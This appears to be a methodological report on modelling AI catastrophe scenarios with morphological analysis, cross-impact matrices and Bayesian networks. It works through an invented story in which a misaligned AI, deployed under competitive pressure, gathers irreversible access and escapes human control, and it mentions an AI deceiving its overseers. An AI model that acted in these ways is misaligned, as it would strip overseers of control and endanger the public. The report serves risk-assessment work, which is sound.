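# Turning AI catastrophe scenarios into causal models with morphological analysis, cross-impact matrices and Bayesian networks

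## What a causal model adds to a catastrophe story

Most accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could bring about a catastrophe are prose scenarios describing how advanced systems might come to kill millions of people or leave humanity permanently unable to direct its own affairs. A causal model describes the same course of events more formally. It lists the features that matter, gives each a small set of possible values, and specifies which features affect which others and how strongly. Analysts have three main tools for turning a scenario into a causal model. Morphological analysis lays out the combinations of values and rules out the impossible ones. A cross-impact matrix records how each event changes the chances of the others. A Bayesian network links the features with arrows and attaches probabilities to them, which can be used to calculate the probability of the outcome. Planners,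 engineers and intelligence analysts have used such tools on other problems for decades.

Research on AI risk has been late to adopt causal models. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complained that writers mostly describe the danger in vague terms and seldom set out the steps from today's systems to a catastrophe. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, write that scenarios have since become more sophisticated but are still mostly qualitative, and that scenario writers tend to leave their uncertainty implicit in the discussion or in the choice to tell several stories. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks developers of the most advanced models to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22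 experts, found no consensus on what those methods are.

### A short story and its gaps

In a story invented for illustration, several companies compete to sell the most capable AI agents. One of them trains a misaligned system, which pursues aims its developers did not intend. Because rivals are close behind, the company cuts testing short and deploys the system in banks, laboratories and ministries, where too few people check what it does. The system gains access and resources that nobody can take back, and people permanently lose control of it. A visible failure some months earlier might have changed the outcome.

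The individual links are familiar from the literature. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a work on detecting loss of control from public sources, describes growing concern that leading developers weaken their safety commitments under competitive pressure, for instance by releasing models without publishing safety evaluations. The research group Convergence Analysis suggests that an AI accident could act as a "warning shot" and improve society's response. But the story joins these links with "because", "where" and "and", which leave much about how the links are related unspecified.

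Some steps in a catastrophe story may be necessary, while others may only be typical. If a misaligned system could escape control from a single laboratory, the catastrophe does not depend on the banks and ministries in the story. Competition may also be unnecessary, since a monopolist in a hurry could make the same mistakes.

Steps may also share a cause. Competition both shortens the testing and widens the deployment, so two safeguards fail together, and a reader who treats the failures as independent will underestimate how likely the ending is. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) centres on a shared cause of this kind. It hypothesises that non-great-power conflict makes people more likely to deploy misaligned systems and give them dangerous powers, while also making it harder or costlier to detect and contain the result.

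Then there is the warning. Nothing in the story explains how a visible failure would have changed the course. A government might respond by demanding stronger oversight, or the company might patch the fault and carry on. Weak oversight, for its part, makes failures more likely but makes it less likely that anyone notices them, so oversight and warnings affect each other in a circle. (The philosopher Adam Bales has built a whole account of AI catastrophe, the polycrisis account, around harms that interact.)

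Longer, more detailed scenarios still have these gaps. *AI 2027*, a long and deliberately concrete scenario with a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, depicts "one of many possible futures". A later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, gives the leading company two rivals only a month behind it and revisits the assumption that the company can simply shut down a misaligned model. Changing these two assumptions took a whole new narrative, whereas with a causal model an analyst can change the relevant entries and recalculate the result.

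### The story as six variables

A variable is a feature of the situation, and its states are the values it can take. These states are mutually exclusive and cover every case. The invented story reduces to five variables and an outcome, each with two states.

| Variable | States | Phrase from the story |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | high, low | "rivals are close behind" |
| Misalignment | present, absent | "aims its developers did not intend" |
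| Oversight | weak, strong | "too few people check what it does" |
| Deployment | wide, limited | "banks, laboratories and ministries" |
| Warning incident | yes, no | "a visible failure some months earlier" |
| Catastrophe (the outcome) | yes, no | "people lose control of it for good" |

Classifying the outcome only as "catastrophe: yes" or "catastrophe: no" is crude. *Signals in the Noise* treats loss of control as a matter of degree and uses a three-part scale from earlier work: deviations that people can contain easily, bounded loss of control that is hard but not impossible to contain, and strict loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent. Only strict loss of control counts as "yes" in the table, so "no" includes some very bad outcomes. An analyst could give the outcome three states, but would then have more combinations to judge.

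"Scenario" can mean either a described course of events or one combination of states. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses roughly the first sense, defining a risk scenario as an ordered chain from one hazard, or source of harm, to a concrete harm. Convergence Analysis uses the second. Six two-state variables have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and the invented story is one of them: high pressure, misalignment, weak oversight, wide deployment, no warning, catastrophe. The other 63 have not yet been told as stories, and some of them make no sense.

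A threat model describes the specific mechanisms by which a harm could come about. In the story, the mechanism is the system gathering "access and resources that nobody can take back"; without it, the combination of states includes an outcome but doesn't explain how it is reached. Touzet and colleagues apply "threat modelling" mainly to cases with an adversary who intends harm, and Chin prefers "risk modelling" for the same reason. The AI safety literature uses the term more loosely. *Threat Model Literature Review*, for example, covers accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to existential catastrophe. The looser sense fits the story, which has no human attacker.

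### Probabilities, joint and conditional

Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that competitive pressure is high with probability 0.6, and that oversight is weak with probability 0.7 if pressure is high and 0.2 if it is low. The last two figures are conditional probabilities, the probability of one state given another, and the first is written P(weak | high) = 0.7. Multiplying the probability of a pressure level by the conditional probability of an oversight state gives the probability of the pair, so high pressure and weak oversight occur together with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

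| Illustrative numbers | Oversight weak | Oversight strong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure high | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Pressure low | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The four inner cells are a joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of states, adding up to one. The whole story would need 64 cells. Any conditional probability can be calculated from the joint distribution by division. If an inspector finds that oversight is weak ("too few people check what it does"), the probability that pressure is high becomes 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. This is easy to confuse with the 0.7 above, which is the probability that oversight is weak if pressure is high.

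A shared cause can make two failures more likely to occur together than they would be if they were independent. Continuing with the same made-up numbers, suppose deployment is wide with probability 0.8 under high pressure and 0.3 under low pressure, and that deployment and oversight are independent once the level of pressure is fixed. Deployment is then wide with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. Treating the two failures as independent gives a probability of 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 for weak oversight together with wide deployment. The correct figure is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, which is a fifth higher, and the gap can grow much larger when more steps depend on the same cause. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current AI risk models assume independence, and that the assumption is rarely justified: a system that is good at writing malicious software, for example,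 is probably also good at evading detection.

Causal influence is more than a conditional probability. Pressure influences oversight if changing the pressure from outside, say by a treaty that ends the race, would change the probability that oversight is weak. Given the figure of 0.84, an observer who finds weak oversight has good reason to suspect high pressure, but hiring more inspectors would not slow down the rivals who are "close behind". A table of probabilities looks the same whichever way the influence runs, so the modeller has to determine the direction from knowledge of how companies behave.

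### How a causal model differs from a list, a narrative and an argument

A list of risks doesn't show how they affect one another. Jackson and colleagues note that many entries overlap in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of possible and observed AI risks. Such a catalogue could list competitive pressure and weak oversight as separate items without linking them. Sorting the items into a taxonomy helps people notice omissions but adds no causes. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of techniques from other industries, classes taxonomies as aids to identifying risks, and causal mapping and cross-impact analysis as ways to analyse them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) goes a step beyond a list by describing misalignment, harmful use, organisational failure and competitive deployment as distinct but interacting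 pathways, and a causal model has to begin with those interactions.

A narrative puts events in order, and readers can easily mistake order for cause. An argument gives reasons to believe a conclusion, as the premises do in Joseph Carlsmith's case for taking power-seeking AI seriously. A premise can be an excellent reason for believing something without causing it. "The company published no safety evaluation, so its oversight is probably weak" is a fair inference, but forcing the company to publish one might not strengthen its oversight. Safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to defend a system as safe enough to release, also consist of premises supporting a conclusion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) contrasts them with its own approach, which follows "a chronological or causal logic rather than an argumentative logic" and aims to map all the risk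 scenarios for a model, including those that aren't relevant to any particular line of argument.

A causal model commits its author to more than any of these. Drawing an arrow from pressure to oversight, or leaving it out, is a claim that a colleague can dispute on its own. Much of the benefit comes before anyone adds numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* assesses its pathways only qualitatively, but they are still precise enough to argue with. Jackson and colleagues likewise think that building a model is useful before it is fully quantified, because the work exposes assumptions, missing evidence and bottlenecks.

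One serious objection, from Convergence Analysis, is that diagrams of this sort are fragile, because they take a lot of work to get right at the start and a straightforward one is unlikely to capture something both unprecedented and complex. The group adds that safety engineering has moved away from simple chains of cause and effect. Chin makes a related point about tightly coupled systems, where small failures can combine into a disaster even though every part seems to work as intended. These are good reasons not to trust any single diagram, but weaker reasons to return to prose, which has the same missing connections and makes them harder to see.

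Each of the three tools helps with a question that the story leaves open. Morphological analysis requires the analyst to decide which combinations of states are possible. Perhaps strong oversight and the wide deployment of a misaligned system cannot occur together, or perhaps they can if the system deceives its overseers. The cross-impact matrix records what influences what, and in which direction. To estimate how probable the catastrophe is, given everything else, the analyst needs a Bayesian network or something like it. It makes sense to leave the probabilities until last because, as Touzet and colleagues argue, nobody can calculate conditional probabilities without first having a coherent account of how the events are related.

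### Coherent, repeatable, accurate

People who call a model reliable may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Probability judgements are coherent if they can all belong to one joint distribution. An expert who accepts the illustrative figures above but puts the overall probability of weak oversight at 0.65 is incoherent, because the other figures fix it at 0.50. Software can catch such errors, but it is less clear whether avoiding them makes judgements more accurate. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, report that most earlier studies found only weak links between coherence and accuracy, although in some forecasting studies, giving more weight to the more coherent forecasters improved the pooled forecast by over 30 per cent compared with a simple average.

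Repeatability means that another analysis of the same problem gives much the same result. *Risk Analysis Foundations* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) calls this "reliability" and distinguishes it from validity, the degree to which an analysis describes what it sets out to describe. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared seven teams' analyses of one ammonia storage plant. Their estimates for the rupture of one pipe ranged from 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ a year, a factor of 20,000. The teams had made different assumptions. One counted 10 metres of pipe and others 900, and one assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year while others assumed it ran all year. The teams agreed far more closely on rankings, and all six that calculated frequencies put the bursting of a truck's tank among the least likely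 accidents. Stricter instructions seem to reduce the spread. In a Dutch exercise, *Benchmark risk analysis models*, the participants' results differed by only about a factor of ten, and differed more where the prescribed method was less well described.

Probabilities are accurate if they match what happens over many cases, so that about one in ten of the events to which an analyst gives 10 per cent occur. Seven teams that share a bad database can agree perfectly and all be wrong. The probability of the catastrophe in the story can't be checked this way, because the catastrophe has never happened and there is no series of cases to count. Jackson and colleagues say that nobody can show that a risk model is valid without outcomes to test it against, and that the purpose of these models is to help avoid those outcomes. An analyst can still test some parts of the model. For example, there have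 been enough releases to check whether companies with close rivals spend less time on testing before a release.

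## Morphological analysis and the space of possible combinations

The invented story has five two-state variables besides its outcome, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Morphological analysis is a procedure for deciding which of these combinations could happen, and it doesn't need probabilities.

### From telescopes to software

Fritz Zwicky, an astrophysicist, developed morphological analysis in the 1940s. Biologists and linguists already used "morphology" for the study of how the parts of a body or a word fit together, and Zwicky wanted to study ideas and social problems in the same way. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) describes an example from 1948, in which Zwicky set out to cover every possible type of telescope. One row of a table listed recording devices, such as photographic plates and photocells. Another listed what the optical parts do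 to the light, such as reflecting or refracting it. Taking one entry from each row gives a possible telescope, whether or not anyone has built it. In 1962 Zwicky did the same for propulsion systems, using six variables with 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 states, which multiply to give 576 types.

Zwicky worked by hand and marked a pair of states only as possible or impossible. In the mid-1990s Tom Ritchey, then at the Swedish defence research agency, developed software that made it practical to record why a pair was excluded and how firmly. In Ritchey's version, a small group of specialists chooses the variables and lists the states of each in a table called the morphological field. Ritchey also allows variables whose states can hold at the same time, but those in the invented story all have mutually exclusive states. Taking one state from each variable gives a candidate scenario. The group then judges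 whether each pair of states from different variables could occur together. Ritchey (2015) calls this step the cross-consistency assessment in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*. The software keeps the combinations that contain no excluded pair.

Groups rarely get through these steps in one pass, because judging the pairs exposes vague definitions. Ritchey calls the assessment a "garbage detector" for this reason. In the invented story, "weak oversight" is probably too vague. It could mean too few inspectors or inspectors with no power to stop a release, and a group has to choose a meaning before it can judge whether weak oversight is compatible with limited deployment.

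Five variables form ten pairs, each with 2 × 2 = 4 pairs of states, so the story needs 40 judgements, which is more work than reading through all 32 combinations. Judging pairs saves work in larger fields, because each new variable multiplies the number of combinations, while the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of variables. With nine variables of four states each, 576 judgements cover 262,144 combinations. Ritchey (2022) writes in *General Morphological Analysis* that the assessment can shrink a typical field by 90 or even 99 per cent.

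### Excluding a single pair

Suppose the group decides that high competitive pressure and limited deployment cannot occur together, because a company with close rivals will sell to any willing buyer. The other three variables can still take either state, so this one exclusion removes 2³ = 8 combinations, a quarter of the field.

| Misalignment | Oversight | Warning | What the lost case might look like (invented) |
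|---|---|---|---|
| present | strong | yes | A regulator reacts to the failure by capping deployment |
| present | strong | no | Inspectors find the fault and keep the system in the laboratory |
| present | weak | yes | Nobody checks the system, but the failure scares off customers |
| present | weak | no | A shortage of chips happens to hold the company back |
| absent | strong | yes | A licensing rule passed after the failure delays a safe system |
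| absent | strong | no | An existing licensing rule delays a safe system |
| absent | weak | yes | A failure with a harmless cause scares off customers |
| absent | weak | no | The system is safe and sells badly |

The group's reason for its decision shows only that the pair is improbable. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, deployment is limited in a fifth of the cases with high pressure, so the pair has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Removing the pair excludes the cases a regulator might most want to bring about, in which the race continues but a rule or an inspector keeps a misaligned system out of the banks and ministries.

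Because each variable has only two states, the exclusion means that high pressure always leads to wide deployment. Analysts use a finished field to ask "what if" questions by fixing one state and seeing which others are compatible with it. Anyone who fixed limited deployment here would see only low pressure, and might conclude that only ending the race can limit deployment. But the group had already assumed this when it excluded that one pair of states.

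In *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, Johansen (2018) describes a Norwegian defence-planning exercise in which one judgement about Russia's capacity removed every scenario of regime change. He recommends changing individual judgements to see how the result responds. Dividing states more finely can also help. For example, "limited deployment" covers both a staged release to a few supervised customers and a system that never leaves the laboratory. A group that separated the two might exclude only the second.

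### Grounds for exclusion

Ritchey distinguishes logical, empirical and normative exclusions. A logical exclusion follows from the meaning of the words. In a model of Swedish bomb-shelter policy, building shelters only in the largest cities contradicted giving everyone in the country the same quality of shelter. Empirical exclusions rest on knowledge of the world. A study at a Japanese disaster research centre, for example, excluded earthquake prevention because nobody can do it yet. Normative exclusions rule out what people consider unethical or bad policy. Swedish fire chiefs excluded giving rescue services expensive specialised equipment without the training to use it, although this would be possible.

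None of the 40 pairs in the invented story is a logical contradiction. Excluding high pressure with limited deployment is an empirical judgement, which is a problem partly because Ritchey's empirical category includes "highly improbable" pairs as well as impossible ones. An engineer looking for a workable telescope loses little by discarding improbable combinations, but an analyst of catastrophes is often looking for them. Ritchey also provides a milder mark for pairs that are possible but unlikely or far-fetched, and high pressure with limited deployment belongs under it. Kempf (2015), in *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling*, notes that users of the software can switch combinations containing pairs with this mark on and off.

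Excluding combinations on normative grounds is even riskier for this purpose. A group that ruled out the wide deployment of a misaligned system as unacceptable would remove the original story from the field.

Ritchey also warns against excluding a pair because of a connection that runs through a third variable. Competitive pressure tends to weaken oversight and widen deployment, so strong oversight with wide deployment may look odd. But in the illustrative numbers, oversight and deployment don't affect each other at any given level of pressure, so excluding the pair would count the effect of pressure twice. Newcomers often look for incompatibilities between every two variables and end up with too few combinations. Most fields keep between 1 and 10 per cent of their combinations, by Ritchey's account, but fields about the distant future often keep far more because it is hard to rule much out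 with confidence. A field of AI catastrophes that shrinks by 99 per cent should therefore arouse suspicion.

### Contradictions among three states

Three states can be incompatible even when any two of them are compatible. In Kempf's example, a group of friends planning a holiday can have any two of a stay longer than a week, an all-inclusive hotel and a price under €500, but not all three. Ruling out incompatible pairs cut Kempf's field from 16,200 combinations to 4,641. Kempf then judged 678 selected triples and excluded 144, which left 1,786. So more than 60 per cent of the combinations that had passed the pairwise check contained a three-way contradiction. This proportion is probably unusually high, since the cost of a holiday depends on most of the other choices.

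In the invented story, any two of misalignment, strong oversight and wide deployment can occur together. A group that thinks the system could not deceive its overseers should still exclude the combination of all three, which removes 2² = 4 combinations. Excluding one of the pairs instead would remove eight, including four that the group considers possible.

Five two-state variables have 80 triples of states but only 32 full combinations, so it is easier to read the combinations one by one. For larger fields, Kempf suggests first picking out the sets of three variables whose states seem likely to clash.

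### What a surviving combination leaves open

A judgement that two states can coexist has no direction. If high pressure is compatible with weak oversight, then weak oversight is compatible with high pressure, so a cross-consistency assessment needs only half a matrix. The group may well discuss causes while making the judgement, but it records only whether the states are compatible. Johansen therefore treats the resulting scenarios as static points, with no process of cause and effect.

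The combinations don't show the order of events either. One that includes wide deployment and a warning incident could describe a company that saw a failure and went ahead anyway, or one whose wide deployment led to the failure. The field represents both cases the same way, though a government would want to respond to them differently.

Counting combinations also doesn't give probabilities. Excluding high pressure with limited deployment leaves 24 combinations, and pressure is high in eight of them, or a third. But the illustrative probability of high pressure was 0.6, and it would still be about 0.55 if the analyst dropped the excluded combinations and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

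De Waal and Ritchey (2007), in *Combining morphological analysis and Bayesian networks for strategic decision support*, see the fact that morphological analysis doesn't specify causes as a reason to do it before building a Bayesian network. They argue that a group can concentrate on defining the variables and their states if it postpones the question of what causes what.

### A field for the future of AI

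*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applies a variant of the method to AI on a much larger scale. It uses 14 variables covering the technology (such as its capability, how fast it advances and how widely it spreads), its social setting (such as the degree of competition) and its control (such as safety techniques and governance). Each variable has three or four states. The paper reports 47 states in total, although its lists contain 46, and 15,116,544 possible combinations.

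Ritchey's approach relies on a small working group, but Kilian and colleagues ran a survey instead because they thought the subject was too disputed for a small group. They approached AI researchers, including some at leading companies, as well as risk analysts and members of online forums on AI alignment. Respondents rated each state separately for its likelihood and for its impact on society and security. The team received 79 completed surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many respondents found harder to judge.

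Respondents gave the highest impact rating, 0.88 out of 1, to a fast takeoff, in which an AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within days or less. However, they rated its likelihood at only 0.45. They rated an AI arms race at 0.86 for impact and 0.67 for likelihood, and influence-seeking by AI systems at 0.84 and 0.65.

The team scored each pair of states by averaging the two states' ratings. Human-level AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive, moderately fast takeoff had 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53. The team calculated impact scores the same way. A clustering algorithm then sorted 1,120 scored pairs into four groups, and the team wrote a scenario for each. In "Balancing Act", AI progresses slowly in a world of inward-looking countries. In "Accelerating Change", powerful corporations outpace the institutions meant to manage them. The danger in "Shadow Intelligent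 Networks" comes from many interacting AI agents, and in "Emergence" it comes from a fast takeoff in a centralised project outside the West. The team judged "Emergence" the least likely and most severe of the four.

These averages are hard to interpret. If the ratings were probabilities, the pair above could have a probability of at most 0.51, because two states can't be more likely to occur together than the less likely one is to occur at all. If the states were also independent, the pair's probability would be 0.51 × 0.55 = 0.28. But the ratings don't behave like probabilities. The ratings for the three possible timelines are 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43, which add up to 1.51 even though only one timeline can come true.

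Averaging cannot detect contradictions either. The survey defined low capability as AI staying roughly where it was at the time, which is incompatible with a fast takeoff to superintelligence, yet averaging gives that pair a likelihood of 0.36. Kilian and colleagues write that they removed inconsistent pairs, but they appear to have removed very few. Their 14 variables have 981 pairs of states from different variables. Adding the three superintelligence scenarios in the appendix as a fifteenth variable brings the total to 1,119, almost exactly the number of pairs they clustered.

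The team acknowledges that some of its variables overlap or depend on one another, and it presents the four futures as an exploration, not a forecast. The field is a useful list of what an AI scenario should specify. Another group could use the same 14 variables and check whether the two states in each of the 981 pairs can coexist.

### Language models as assistants

That would take a working group a long time, but language models can help with the first draft. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of what human technology might look like a thousand years from now, used the language model Claude to help judge pairs of states on a scale from 0 (inconsistent) to 3 (highly consistent). Claude saved the researchers significant time but got some things wrong, and they made the final decisions themselves. Models have improved greatly since then, so those mistakes are a poor guide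 to how well a current model would do.

Language models can also suggest the variables. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) used them to study the future of generative AI with the Delphi method, a structured survey that normally relies on human experts. The models brought up factors such as geopolitical tension and regulation, which could be used directly as variables in a morphological field. The results were sensitive to the starting conditions, so a field based on a single run might differ from one based on another run.

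When a model judges pairs, wrongly excluding one is worse than wrongly keeping one. The combinations containing an excluded pair disappear, and nobody has a reason to look for them, whereas a reader may notice nonsensical combinations that stay on the list. People checking a model's draft should therefore start with the exclusions.

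## Cross-impact matrices and cross-impact balances

A morphological field can show that high competitive pressure and weak oversight may occur together, but not whether either causes the other. A cross-impact matrix has separate cells for the effect of pressure on oversight and the effect of oversight on pressure. Experts fill the cells with probabilities in the original method, from the 1960s, and with scores on a small scale in a later variant, cross-impact balances (CIB).

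### From a card game to a computer program

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed the cross-impact method in 1966 and first used it in a game called *Future*. As Gordon recounts in *Cross-Impact Method* (1994), each card described a future event and gave its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how the event changed the probabilities of others, perhaps raising one by 10 per cent and lowering another by 15. The events that had happened by the end of the game made up a scenario. Players could also "invest" in an event they wanted, and the best investment might be a less obvious event that made the desired one more likely.

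In 1968 Gordon and a colleague programmed a computer to play the game many times. In the version Gordon describes, analysts choose a set of events, usually between 10 and 40, and experts estimate the probability that each will occur by some future year. The experts then consider the events in pairs and answer the question "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" Each event can affect all the others but not itself, so k events require k² − k answers. That is 90 answers for 10 events and 1,560 for 40, and Gordon warns that experts are likely to lose concentration before the end.

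The program works with odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If event 2 raises the probability of event 1 from 0.25 to 0.60, the odds of event 1 rise from 0.33 to 1.50, a factor of 4.5. When several events change the probability in the same direction, their factors can be multiplied. Two events that each multiplied the odds by 4.5 would raise the probability from 0.25 to 0.87, whereas multiplying the probability twice by 2.4 (0.60/0.25) would give 1.44, which is impossible.

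In a single play, the program picks an event at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the event's current probability, the event occurs, and the program multiplies the odds of the other events by the corresponding factors. Otherwise, the event doesn't occur, and the program applies a second set of factors. It then repeats these steps for the remaining events. After many plays, the share of plays in which an event occurred becomes its new probability.

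Koessler and Schuett encourage AI companies to try the method before important decisions, but they warn that random runs like these concentrate on the most likely scenarios and may neglect extreme ones. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will most likely never occur in 1,000 runs. But a modern computer can do millions of runs, so this objection is now much weaker.

The random order is a more serious problem. In Gordon's five-event example about the chemical industry, one event is that much chemical research moves from experiments to computers, and another is that companies get declining returns from conventional research. Declining returns have an initial probability of 0.20, which the experts would lower to 0.05 if research moved to computers. But when Gordon made the move to computers certain and ran the program again, the probability of declining returns fell only to 0.13. This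 is probably because the program settles declining returns first in about half the plays, before the move to computers can affect them. The average of the initial and adjusted probabilities is 0.125 here, and averages calculated the same way are within 0.01 of every other figure in Gordon's two test runs.

So the method seems to halve the effect of each event on each other event because of the order in which it plays them, not because of anything about the chemical industry. In the invented story, the warning incident came "some months earlier", in time to affect oversight. A program that put the warning after the other events in half its plays would make warnings look less useful than the experts think they are.

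### Limits on the answers

Experts can estimate the initial probabilities in two ways. They can judge each event as if none of the others will happen and let the program add the influences between events. Or they can take the other events into account from the start, which Gordon considers more elegant. In that case, the initial probabilities limit which conditional probabilities the experts can give afterwards.

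Suppose event n has a probability of 0.50 and event m a probability of 0.60. Out of 100 equally likely futures, n occurs in 50 and m in 60. Since 50 and 60 add up to 110, at least 10 futures must contain both events, and at most 50 can. The probability of n given m therefore lies between 10/60 and 50/60, or about 0.17 and 0.83.

The general rule comes from splitting the probability of n into the futures with m and the futures without it:

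P(n) = P(m) × P(n | m) + P(not m) × P(n | not m)

The largest possible value of P(n | m) comes from setting P(n | not m) to 0, and the smallest from setting it to 1. This gives

[P(n) + P(m) − 1] / P(m) ≤ P(n | m) ≤ P(n) / P(m)

where a lower limit below 0 counts as 0 and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. An expert who answers 0.90 in the example has to change either that answer or one of the initial probabilities. Gordon regards what people learn from such corrections as one of the method's major benefits.

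The upper limit is especially useful for rare events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert gives catastrophe a probability of 0.01 and misalignment a probability of 0.20. The probability of catastrophe given misalignment can then be at most 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05, so the expert cannot consistently also believe that a misaligned system would probably lead to catastrophe.

### Testing Gordon's own matrix

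Gordon illustrates the method with four unnamed events, whose initial probabilities are 0.25, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.50. The matrix has twelve entries, two for each pair of events. The table shows each pair's entries side by side, along with the probability that both events occur, calculated separately from each entry.

| Pair | Second event, if the first occurs | First event, if the second occurs | Both occur, by the first entry | Both occur, by the second entry |
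|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.24 |
| Events 1 and 3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.2125 | 0.1125 |
| Events 1 and 4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Events 2 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| Events 2 and 4 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Events 3 and 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.275 |

All twelve entries are within the limits, but the limits apply to one entry at a time. The two entries for a pair of events must also agree with each other. The probability that events 1 and 2 both occur should equal both P(2) × P(1 | 2) and P(1) × P(2 | 1), but the first is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 and the second is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. The entries therefore can't all be ordinary conditional probabilities. The other five pairs fail the same test. For events 3 and 4, the two products are 0.45 and 0.275.

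In three of the six pairs, the two entries even imply effects in opposite directions. Event 1 raises the probability of event 3 from 0.75 to 0.85, while event 3 lowers the probability of event 1 from 0.25 to 0.15. This is impossible for ordinary conditional probabilities, because if learning that one event has occurred makes another more likely, learning that the second has occurred must also make the first more likely.

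Assuming that the experts judged each event in isolation doesn't help. In a pair of events taken alone, each event would then have to multiply the other's odds by the same factor, but the factors for events 1 and 2 are 4.5 and 1.5.

Running the program might not reveal the problem. With only events 1 and 2, the results would settle at the initial probabilities of 0.25 and 0.40. The two events would occur together in about 18 per cent of plays, halfway between the two contradictory figures. With more events, Gordon suggests treating a gap between initial and final probabilities as a sign of inconsistent judgements or of missing interactions among three or more events, but the two-event case shows that judgements can be inconsistent without producing a gap.

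### What the entries mean

The chemical example suggests that the experts' answers may still be sensible. Declining returns raise the probability that research moves to computers from 0.25 to 0.50, presumably because companies look for a better way of working. The move to computers then lowers the probability of declining returns from 0.20 to 0.05, presumably because the better way works. These answers are consistent as descriptions of what each event would cause, even though treating them as conditional probabilities gives two different values for the chance of both events, 0.10 and 0.0125.

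The same thing can happen in the invented story. In the illustrative numbers used earlier, pressure is high with probability 0.60 and oversight is weak with probability 0.50. Learning that oversight is weak raises the probability of high pressure to 0.84, but weakening oversight from outside would leave it at 0.60. So the cell for the effect of weak oversight on high pressure should contain 0.84 if the entries are conditional probabilities and 0.60 if they describe causal effects. With the causal entries, the matrix fails the test even though every entry is right, because the probability of high pressure together with weak oversight is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 when calculated from high pressure and 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 when calculated from weak oversight.

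Researchers in the 1970s disagreed about which reading to adopt. Norman Dalkey, one of the developers of the Delphi method, used conditional probabilities. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, also worked out the conditions a set of probabilities must meet to be admissible, and had misgivings about how people were using cross-impact analysis. Under the conditional-probability reading, the results have a definite meaning, and an analyst can detect and correct contradictions.

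But analysts also want to test policies, and conditional probabilities can give the wrong answer about a policy's effects. In the invented story, making strong oversight certain would appear to cut the probability of high pressure from 0.60 to 0.36. Gordon tests policies this way, by changing the probability of an event and seeing what follows, and describes tracing the results back through "chains of causality". This method only makes sense if the matrix entries describe causes.

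Murray Turoff preferred a causal reading. Most of the events in a matrix can happen only once, so there are no frequencies behind the answers, and an expert is estimating how one event would change the prospects of another. On this view, the two entries for a pair don't have to produce the same joint probability, but the analyst loses a check on careless answers. Schindler's (1979) master's thesis, *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, discusses Turoff's approach under the heading "Assumed consistency". Experts can still look at the results and reconsider any answers that led to something absurd, but this is a weaker check, since a careless answer may well lead to something plausible.

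Turoff also produced scenarios by assuming that events with probabilities below 0.5 don't occur and the rest do. This is unsuitable for studying catastrophes, because an outcome with a probability of 10 per cent would appear in a scenario only if other events raised its probability to at least 0.5.

SMIC, a French method from 1974, goes further in checking experts' answers by asking for the probability of each event both if another occurs and if it doesn't. The second question is useful because experts may not realise what their other answers imply. In Gordon's four-event matrix, event 1 has a probability of 0.25, of which 0.24 comes from futures that contain event 2. That leaves 0.01 for futures without event 2, which have a total probability of 0.60, so the probability of event 1 in those futures is 0.01 / 0.60, or less than 2 per cent. An expert who was asked directly might well give a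 much higher figure and discover the contradiction.

SMIC then replaces the experts' answers with a nearby coherent set. This may be an improvement if the experts made mistakes, but if they were describing causes, it changes sound answers, possibly into ones that no expert would defend. Even coherent answers about pairs don't fix the probabilities of larger combinations. Suppose three events each have a probability of 0.5 and each pair occurs together with a probability of 0.25. The probability that all three occur could then be anything from 0 to 0.25. Jackson and Lawton derived limits on the probability that several events all occur and suggested using these instead of random runs. For a catastrophe that depends on several failures at once, such a range is more informative than a single figure that depends on how a program combines the pairs. Gordon says that important interactions may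 involve three or more events, but that asking about them would greatly increase the work.

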